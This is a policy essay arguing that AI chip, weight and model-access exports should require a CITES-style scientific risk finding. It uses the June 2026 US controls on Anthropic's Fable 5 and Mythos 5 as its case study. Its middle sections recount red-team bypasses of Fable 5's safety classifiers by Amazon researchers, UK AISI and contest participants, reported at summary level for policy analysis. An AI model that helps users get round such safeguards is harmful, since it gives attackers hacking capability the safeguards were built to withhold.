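# Making cross-border transfers of dangerous AI capabilities depend on a scientific risk finding

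## The proposal and the background it needs

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, is a 1973 treaty that regulates cross-border trade in wild animals and plants. For most of the species on its lists, an exporter cannot get a permit until a scientific body in the exporting country has advised that the export will not harm the species' survival. Governments also restrict exports of some AI technology, especially advanced chips, through ordinary export licensing. Officials look mainly at who wants the item and what for, and they do not need a scientist's sign-off before granting a license.

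The proposal would apply the approach of CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, to AI exports. A scientific body would have to state in writing that a transfer is acceptably safe before a company could ship a batch of AI chips abroad, send a copy of a trained model to a foreign data centre, or let foreign customers use the model over the internet. This statement, called a risk finding, would be a documented scientific conclusion about the danger that the particular transfer would add. If the body could not conclude that the transfer was acceptably safe, the transfer would not go ahead.

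### CITES in outline

The International Union for Conservation of Nature called for a wildlife trade treaty in 1963. In 1973, delegations from 80 countries negotiated the text in Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (2026). Twenty-one states signed that year, and the treaty, known as CITES, took effect in 1975, after ten had ratified it. It now has 185 Parties: 184 countries and the European Union, according to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service. It covers about 6,610 animal species and 34,310 plant species, and the CITES Secretariat estimated that legal trade in them totaled roughly $11.6 billion from 2016 to 2020.

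The species are divided into three lists. Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction. Commercial trade in them is generally illegal, and the rare lawful shipment needs permits from both the exporting and the importing country. Appendix II is for species that uncontrolled trade could endanger, plus some that look like them. The American black bear is included because inspectors could confuse it with other listed species. Appendix III is for species, such as the walrus, that one country protects at home and for which it asks the others to help control trade. The Parties vote on changes to Appendices I and II at conferences every two or three years, but a country can add a species to Appendix III on its own.

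About 97% of listed species are on Appendix II, so CITES normally allows trade subject to a condition. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *CITES Appendix II Supports Sustainable Use* (2024) corrects the common belief that Appendix II is a ban or a list of endangered species. Appendix II is also the part of the treaty most useful for governing AI, since hardly anyone proposes to stop all trade in chips or all foreign use of models.

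Each Party names two kinds of national body. A Management Authority issues permits, and a Scientific Authority advises on whether an export would be "detrimental to the survival of that species", in the words of the treaty text on InforMEA, a United Nations treaty portal. A conclusion that it would not be is called a non-detriment finding. Under Article IV, the Management Authority may grant an Appendix II export permit only once it has this finding and is satisfied that nobody broke the country's wildlife laws to get the specimen. For live specimens, it must also be satisfied with the transport conditions.

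American ginseng is an example of the whole process. It is a slow-growing forest plant whose root sells for high prices in Asia, and digging up the root kills the plant. It has been listed on CITES Appendix II since 1975.

1. On September 1, 2022, the US Scientific Authority sent a memo to the head of the permits branch, the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *General Advice for the export of wild and wild-simulated American ginseng* (2022). It found that exporting roots from that year's legal harvest in 19 states and on the Menominee reservation would not be detrimental, provided that every root came from a plant at least five years old. The scientists reserved the right to withdraw the finding if new information came in.
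2. Diggers harvested under state or tribal rules. State or tribal officials then inspected and certified the roots, which nobody may move out of the state without that certificate.
3. The exporter applied for a CITES permit. The Management Authority had to determine that the roots were legally acquired and that their export would do no harm to the species. The September memo had already settled the question of harm.
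4. At the port, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture checked the papers and the roots themselves. As the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Ginseng* explains, a plant's stem leaves a scar on the root neck each autumn, so a five-year-old root has four scars, and the inspectors count them.
5. On arrival, the importing country could clear the shipment only against a valid permit, which its own Management Authority then had to cancel and keep. A permit lasts six months and covers one consignment.

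Every Party also reports its trade to the Secretariat each year. The resulting database goes back to 1975 and holds almost 25 million entries, according to a chapter that Sofie Flensborg, a CITES Secretariat official, wrote for the World Trade Organization.

The scientists made one finding for a whole season's harvest, rather than studying each box of roots, and turned it into a condition that a port inspector could check by eye. The permit office dealt with individual consignments. In the same way, a rule that no AI transfer may proceed without a finding would not have to require a new study for every chip order.

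Each country makes its own finding, and the finding can be negative. American ginseng also grows in Canada, where the authorities judged only 49 of 418 recorded populations viable. The Government of Canada's *American ginseng* (2007, revised 2014) concludes that exporting wild roots is detrimental, and Canada issues no permits for them.

### How an ordinary export licence differs

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technology abroad. Governments list controlled items by technical specification. They can also control unlisted items because of their intended use or destination. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the examples of software bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

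In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Under *Part 750*, the chapter of its regulations on licence applications, BIS reviews the item, its end use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any available intelligence. It has nine days to complete a first review and may, within that time, refer the application to other departments, such as Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go to increasingly senior committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, though several kinds of delay do not count towards it.

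Under US licensing rules, technical experts may well contribute, but no separate scientific body has to reach a conclusion before BIS can issue a licence. A department that sends BIS no reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Under CITES, by contrast, doubt and delay count against the exporter, who gets no permit unless the Scientific Authority makes a positive finding.

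The two systems also differ in how they disclose the reasons for a decision. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intends to refuse a licence, it tells the applicant the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind the decision. Under BIS rules, information about licence applications stays confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security approves its release. The bureau's *Freedom of Information Act Program* lists annual reports and country-level licensing statistics among the material BIS posts, but not individual decisions. By contrast, the ginseng memo is public and cites the scientific literature, so anyone can read its reasoning and dispute it.

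Ordinary licensing has one clear advantage for AI because it can take the buyer into account. Exporting a ginseng root does the same harm to the species whoever buys it, so the scientists who make an Appendix II finding can ignore the buyer. With an AI chip or model, most of the danger may come from the buyer. An AI risk finding would therefore have to cover users and uses, and some of the evidence about them would be secret intelligence.

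### What would cross the border

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. An automated training process sets them, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. Unlike exporting a physical good such as ginseng root, sending a copy of the weights leaves the original in place.

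An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* discusses a 2026 example, Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Any export approval requirement is hard to apply to publication because there is no shipment or named recipient. Brockmann also notes that export controls generally exempt software already in the public domain.

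Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. People count it in chips or in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations. Regulators have used it as a stand-in for how capable a model is. A January 2025 US rule would have required licences to export closed weights (those the developer keeps private) to many countries if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule.

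Remote access means using chips or a model over a network while the hardware and weights stay where they are. A foreign company can rent chips in someone else's data centre or send requests to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to reach it. The treaty commentary in *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats both as things a government might deny to outsiders. US law already uses the word "export" broadly, so applying it to remote access is less odd than it sounds, even though nothing moves. Under the "deemed export" rule, which Lawfare describes, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

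### The gate in five parts

Nobody appears to have enacted a gate of this kind for AI, so its design has to come from analogy. On the CITES pattern it would need:

1. A list of the items and capabilities that trigger it. Candidates include chips above a certain performance and models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help materially with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transfers of anything off the list would go ahead as before.
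2. A finding on the marginal risk, the danger a transfer adds beyond what the recipient could already do with other available tools. It would have to take account of safeguards, the measures that stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous capabilities.
3. A finding body, distinct from the office that issues permits. In the United States one candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. The two US CITES authorities share a home as well, in the Fish and Wildlife Service.
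4. A permit that ties the finding to a particular transfer, with conditions and an expiry date.
5. Enforcement: checks on what actually moves, records, and penalties.

Export control already has at least rough versions of three of the five elements: control lists, licences, and inspectors with powers to punish. It lacks the scientific risk finding and an independent body to make it. In that sense, the proposal is smaller than a new treaty system. One government could add it to its existing licensing, though it would then bind only that government's exporters.

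Suppose a US developer wants to keep a copy of its model's weights in a data centre abroad. Under a system like the one for ginseng, the finding body might already have concluded that hosting models of that grade overseas adds acceptably little danger for the next six months, provided the operator meets a stated security standard. The permit office would check that the operator meets the standard and issue a permit for one copy at one site. The analogy works reasonably well up to the point of inspection. A port inspector can count the stem scars on a ginseng root, but it is far from obvious what the equivalent would be for a file. Brockmann observes that transfers of software and technology are much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods, so enforcement has to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics.

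### Where the idea stands

Published work has linked CITES to AI only briefly. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed existing institutions that people had proposed as models for governing AI, and added 24 that they thought promising but underexplored. One of these is the CITES Secretariat, "specifically, its database of national import and export reports". They mention only these trade records, which are part of enforcement, and do not discuss the non-detriment finding.

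No one seems to have developed the idea since. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, went on to argue for a framework convention on AI, a broad treaty with specific obligations where states already agree. Most other writers draw on arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws its lessons from international security agreements. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling AI chips, covers Belfield's plan and several others, and describes international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

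The nuclear comparison fits a technology that few states hold and most want to keep rare. CITES deals with a large commercial trade in which most transfers are acceptable but some do damage. The trade in chips and model access is arguably more like the trade CITES covers.

Some published proposals contain parts of the gate. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a treaty under which states would pause AI once their AI safety institutes determined that its risks had become unacceptable. This gives a scientific judgement direct legal force, but the judgement stops development instead of deciding on a transfer, and the default is reversed, since work continues until the institutes object. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would make US chip restrictions depend on whether the chips have security features that aid oversight or reduce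 misuse. An engineer could verify this hardware condition without assessing what the buyer might do with the chips. Maas and Villalobos summarise a plan by Trager and colleagues that would certify whole jurisdictions and impose trade barriers on uncertified ones.

US practice has meanwhile moved closer than the literature to making transfers depend on a risk finding. By 2026 the government was reviewing the risks of frontier models under a framework that Tech Policy Press calls voluntary in name only, because any company that refuses could face export controls. In June it used those controls to force an Anthropic model off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for lacking a formal testing process and an agreed threshold of danger.

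## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government enforced export controls on access to an AI model for the first time. Officials stopped a transfer because they thought it was dangerous, as they would under a CITES-style gate, but they published no scientific finding to support the decision.

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

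On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, called administration officials and shared a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials and Anthropic then held several calls. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic says the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

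On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade it to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, whether they were abroad or in the United States, and including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

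Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence. It took effect immediately, without public rulemaking. BIS had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found some public basis for that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using this power to restrict all foreigners regardless of country. It also said that treating online access as an export was new.

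On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

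Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. That order makes sense if the main worry is who uses a model, which is what ordinary export licensing is designed to assess. It did not settle whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

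### The dispute over the evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown officials a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

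A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given what officials had told it to expect before the launch. Fox Business also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone who learned the workaround would have had something close to Mythos 5.

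Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. A China-linked group had also reportedly gained access to Mythos already, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

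Anthropic disputes most of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call contained no details, and that nobody refused to fix anything. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence.

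Anthropic's technical defence is an argument about marginal risk. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated these tests on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models were tested on the exploit, and all of them reproduced the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

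These results come from a company defending its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that the researchers had worked on known vulnerabilities and on code in which they had planted flaws.

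Anthropic's comparison, even if right, shows only that Amazon's demonstration was unremarkable. It doesn't show how far a determined attacker could have pushed the same bypass, which is what worried officials. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led a campaign against the controls, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon never claimed to have reached Mythos's strongest capabilities, searching huge programs for flaws and writing complete working attacks.

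The best published evidence for the government comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested the launch version of Fable 5. Its testers found a partial bypass of the safeguards within a few hours, as SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reported. In about two more days they extended the method to some multi-step malicious tasks, though they could not reliably complete long ones. The institute cautioned that these were "interim results from a compressed testing window" and did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

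Anthropic disclosed all this in its system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. But in its June 12 statement, it described the bypasses reported to it as benign or minor. This is hard to reconcile with the British results, unless the company meant only bypasses reported after launch.

Other testers had less success. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards fitted to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two narrow bypasses and no general one. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual protections. The evidence as a whole suggests that the safeguards were unusually strong, but that skilled people could partly get around them in days.

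### What CAISI tested

Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both Fable 5's launch safeguards and the improved ones, and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation, test dates or a statement of its own. Spencer Fane and others repeat the assessment, apparently relying on Anthropic's account.

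The exact dates of CAISI's tests are unclear. Anthropic trained the new classifier in response to the Amazon report and announced CAISI's verdict on June 30, so CAISI must have tested the updated safeguards during the shutdown. It could have tested the original safeguards before or after the launch. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions weeks of pre-launch testing with "the US government" but does not name CAISI.

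If Anthropic reports their verdict fairly, scientists in the Commerce Department thought highly of the original safeguards, which the Commerce Secretary considered too weak to leave in use. This is awkward for the government, but the scientists may have reached their view only after he acted. They may also have meant that the safeguards were strong compared with other companies', which would not settle whether they were strong enough.

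According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company later became more permissive. In the system card for a successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the model will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to the behaviour that alarmed officials in June. Because nobody published a finding in June, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger had passed by then or had always been small.

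### Critics and defenders

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible, but he objected to "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He wanted Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic took a similar position in its June 12 statement, which accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

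Security professionals disputed the risk judgement itself. More than 80 signed an open letter on June 14, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Mythos and Fable were good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", as SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports. They also argued that the ban took a useful tool from defenders. Stamos, who organised the letter, compared the case with aviation, where Boeing knows why the US regulator has grounded one of its aircraft and what it must do to fly again.

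The digital rights group EFF called the controls arbitrary, because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review, and argued that restricting access to software raises free-speech problems. EFF suspects a political motive. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute continued after the export controls ended. A split appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude, and Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This history does not prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but publishing a technical case for the controls would have been his best answer to the charge.

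Few people outside the administration defended the controls. Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, does not endorse them but gives the best argument for acting early. He argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of new danger may act too late. He also doubts that the agencies have the expertise to judge the marginal risk of frontier models, which requires knowing what every other available model can do. Etay Maor, a security executive quoted at the launch, called safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" because the capability stays in the underlying model.

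The argument for acting early justifies an emergency stop while testers find out what a bypass can do. It is much weaker when anyone can already download models with the same capability, and it does not justify keeping the grounds secret for 18 days.

### The voluntary review and the Legion lawsuit

A review process existed on paper. On June 2, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, as DW explains. Officials had 60 days, until the beginning of August, to work out a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models are covered. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Lutnick imposed a licence requirement ten days after Trump signed it.

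Anthropic had gone through something like this review. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The difference matters because an official can fail to object without examining the release, while a finding requires someone to reach a conclusion.

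OpenAI accepted tighter limits. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved partners.

At the end of June, the government had still not published procedures, standards or definitions for the review, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The government does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, or to have announced whether officials met the August deadline. Because the benchmarking is classified, the process could be running without public notice.

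The only known court challenge came from a customer, and Anthropic is not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose software company with developers in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order had immediately cut off its Canadian team and was causing setbacks it could never make up, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Legion asked the judge to suspend the order during the case and ultimately strike it down, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its statutory powers.

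No ruling or dismissal in Legion's lawsuit over the June order seems to have become public by early December. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court nothing to suspend. The government could argue that the case is moot, and Legion could answer that Lutnick has reserved the right to impose controls again.

### What a written finding would have had to state

On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence and criteria behind his order. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks for a response by June 26, but no reply appears to be public. Their questions go a long way towards describing the missing document. For Fable 5, a written risk finding would have had to state:

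1. Which transfer it covered, namely foreign users' online access to Fable 5 with its safeguards on. Mythos 5 needed a separate finding, because it had fewer safeguards and a small circle of vetted users.
2. What the bypass made possible: the hardest task anyone had completed with it, how often it worked, and how much skill and time it took.
3. What the same users could do without Fable 5, based on the same tests run on other models, open-weight ones included.
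4. Why officials expected foreign military intelligence to get hold of the model, in a secret annex if necessary, and why restrictions on particular countries would not have been enough.
5. Who had done the tests and when, including results that pointed the other way.
6. How much added danger the department considered unacceptable, and what Anthropic would have to change to get the model back.

Nobody could have written all of that between Amazon's call on Thursday night and Lutnick's letter on Friday evening, but some of it takes only hours. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that it had found other public models able to discover the same vulnerabilities, and government testers with the Amazon report could have run the same check. Finding out how far the bypass went would have taken longer. UK AISI spent about two days extending its own method and still had not reached the limit.

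Government testers had more time before the launch. They had worked on the safeguards for weeks, and the executive order allows up to 30 days of early access. UK AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Under the CITES default, which bars export without a finding, foreign access would have had to wait until the testers finished, perhaps a few weeks.

Anthropic had publicly warned that some bypasses would be found, so such a finding could have allowed for them, even though it would not have predicted Amazon's technique. The scientists could have accepted narrow bypasses in advance and stated which kind would make them withdraw the finding, much as the ginseng scientists reserved the right to withdraw theirs. Officials could then have compared Amazon's report with those criteria on June 12.

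An emergency power would still be necessary for unforeseen cases. Lutnick could have suspended access that Friday with a page of provisional reasons and a date for the full finding. By June 30 Anthropic had run its comparisons and, by its account, CAISI had tested both sets of safeguards. A deadline of two or three weeks would therefore have been realistic for most of the list, and about as long as the 18 days the models were unavailable.

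## How items get on the list

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 12 order was a letter to one company, Anthropic, and named two of its models. No rule published beforehand specified which abilities would bring a model under export control. A control that treats all exporters alike needs a list, and the people it affects need a way to argue about what belongs on it. The CITES Parties have run such a process for fifty years.

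### From proposal to vote

Only a member government can propose a change to Appendix I or II. Governments submitted 51 proposals for the 2025 conference, which opened in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on November 24. The deadline was June 27, 150 days before the opening, which matches the notice period that Friedman and colleagues (2020) describe.

A proposal is a scientific brief, normally no longer than 12 pages. The government proposing the listing has to name the criterion it thinks the species meets and give evidence on population, threats and trade. It should also consult the other countries where the species lives. Under a regulation reproduced on FindLaw, US officials also consult states, tribes, outside experts and the general public before they decide whether a species qualifies.

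Several bodies then review the proposals. The treaty obliges the CITES Secretariat to give the Parties its findings and recommendations. For commercially exploited fish and other aquatic species, a panel convened by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, compares each proposal with the biological criteria. The panel met for two weeks in July 2025. Two conservation bodies, IUCN and TRAFFIC, supply another analysis, and any government can do its own. Norway's Scientific Authority assessed all 51 proposals and found that 41 met the criteria, four did not, and six had too little data to judge (de Boer, Blaalid and colleagues, 2025, *Assessment of listing proposals submitted for CITES CoP20*).

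A change needs the support of two-thirds of the Parties voting, according to the Congressional Research Service. Delegates can reject the scientific advice, and sometimes they do. The next conference is in Panama in 2028, so a species that becomes threatened now will normally wait two years for a vote, unless a country adds it to Appendix III, which it can do without a vote.

A government that dislikes the result can enter a reservation, and the other members then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. In May 2025 Japan had 32 reservations, all on marine species, while the United States had none. An AI list that allowed reservations would have the same weakness, because the state with the most to sell could opt out of the most important entry.

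### The tests

Under Article II of CITES, a species on Appendix I must be threatened with extinction and must be one that trade affects or may affect. This wording leaves much open to interpretation, and a background paper for CITES delegates recounts that about 1,100 species went on the lists before any criteria existed. Some were listed only because a national law protected them.

In 1994 the Parties to CITES adopted firmer criteria in Resolution Conf. 9.24. The current version, Rev. CoP17, dates from 2016. Under the version before it, *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, a species meets the biological criteria for Appendix I if it shows a marked decline, or if it has a small population or restricted range together with a further weakness, such as fragmentation or continuing losses.

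The Appendix II tests involve a forecast. A species belongs in Appendix II if regulating its trade is necessary to keep it from qualifying for Appendix I in the near future (five to ten years), or if unregulated harvesting could reduce the wild population so far that its survival might be in danger.

An annex offers some numbers:

- For some species that reproduce slowly, a wild population of fewer than 5,000 is small. For some species, a subpopulation of fewer than 500 is very small.
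- A marked historical decline is one that leaves 5% to 30% of the original population. For fish and other exploited aquatic species the range is 5% to 20%.
- A marked recent decline is a loss of half or more in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For small populations, a loss of 20% in five years or two generations may be enough.

The Parties adopted these figures as guidelines and explicitly not as thresholds, because no single number suits both a whale and an orchid.

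The oceanic whitetip shark is a good species to test the listing criteria on. A draft proposal in CITES's *Consideration of proposals for amendment of Appendices I and II* (2024) called for moving it from Appendix II to Appendix I because of marked decline. DIVE Magazine's *Oceanic whitetips uplisted to CITES Appendix I* puts the loss at more than 80–90% in three generations. That is far beyond the guideline for a recent decline, but for aquatic species the historical decline should count for more. A loss of 80–90% leaves 10–20% of the starting population. The guideline for slow breeders, as most sharks are, is 15–20%, so the whitetip is within or below that range if the magazine's estimate is right. Norway's scientists thought the species qualified, but FAO's did not. The Parties approved the move by 110 votes to 22, according to Robin des Bois' *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces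 of bad news*.

### Look-alikes, annotations and the way off the list

Under the look-alike rule, the Parties may also add a species with a healthy population to Appendix II if enforcement officers would be unlikely to tell it from a listed species in the form in which people trade it. Two animals that are easy to tell apart in the wild may be hard to distinguish as dried meat or strips of skin. The rule therefore creates paperwork for people whose trade does no harm.

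Annotations narrow which products a listing covers. In 2025 South Africa proposed listing its population of the abalone *Haliotis midae* with the note "dried specimens only". The United States wanted to exempt thin slices of cultivated American ginseng root in retail packaging. A good annotation covers the products that dominate the trade, in words an inspector can apply.

Getting off the list is slow by design. A species in Appendix I must first move to Appendix II, where the Parties monitor the effects of trade for at least two intervals between conferences, or roughly six years, before it can be removed. That move requires a safeguard, such as an export quota or proof that there is little demand for trade in the species. The Parties should not delete a species from Appendix II if it would probably qualify for listing again in the near future. Under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 14.8 (Rev.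 CoP16)*, specialist committees periodically check whether old listings still fit the data.

The bontebok, a South African antelope, entered Appendix I in 1975 and moved to the less strict Appendix II in 1981. In 2025 South Africa proposed removing it from the list altogether. De Boer and colleagues supported the removal, although fewer than 1,000 genetically pure animals remain in the natural range, well under the 5,000 guideline. Trade isn't what threatens the bontebok. Numbers in the range have been stable since 2004, and the 100 to 300 specimens exported each year are mostly hunting trophies from ranches.

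An AI list would need the same two-part test, because requiring an export permit for a model that anyone can already download would prevent almost nothing, even if the model is very dangerous.

### How governments list technology

Export control officials have their own criteria, which start from military usefulness. The best-known multilateral lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control and then apply the controls through national law. Under the selection criteria in its compendium of best practices (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018), a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The members then consider whether the item is available from countries outside the group, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively and control its export effectively,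 and whether another regime already controls it.

Foreign availability has no real counterpart in CITES. A country that stops exporting its own wild ginseng protects those plants whatever its neighbours do, but refusing to sell a chip or a model achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. When Anthropic defended itself in June by saying that other public models had found the same software flaws, it was in effect making a claim about availability.

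Objective specification is the harder criterion to meet for AI. In an Oxford thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) argues that cooperation on export controls assumes governments can know whom to control, control transfers across borders, and define the items. A chip can be defined by the specifications on its data sheet, but whether a model is "able to help materially with a cyberattack" is a judgement on which two competent testers could disagree.

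Wassenaar members can change their lists faster than the CITES Parties can. The Wassenaar Arrangement's current *Control Lists* include amendments from December 2025. But members decide by consensus, according to a WTO document on export regulation. Russia is a member, so an entry for AI models would need its consent. The entry would not bind China, which is not a member.

The United States can also act alone. Under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The process normally includes public comment. The State Department must then propose the technology to the multilateral regimes, and if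 it is still not on their lists after three years, the agencies can decide whether to keep controlling it unilaterally.

These factors are sensible, but they mostly concern whether a control would work and what downsides it would have. The statute addresses the size of the danger only through the phrase "essential to national security", and gives no way to measure it. CITES is stronger on this point because its criteria mainly concern how threatened a species is. An AI list would need both kinds of criteria.

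### The nearest things to an AI list

The January 2025 US rule on closed weights added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% efficiency, would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the entry could also cover weights produced abroad if the data centre that made them relied on controlled US chips. Companies based in certain favoured countries could receive listed weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely. The Bureau also warned cloud providers that a foreign customer training such a model might be about to export it.

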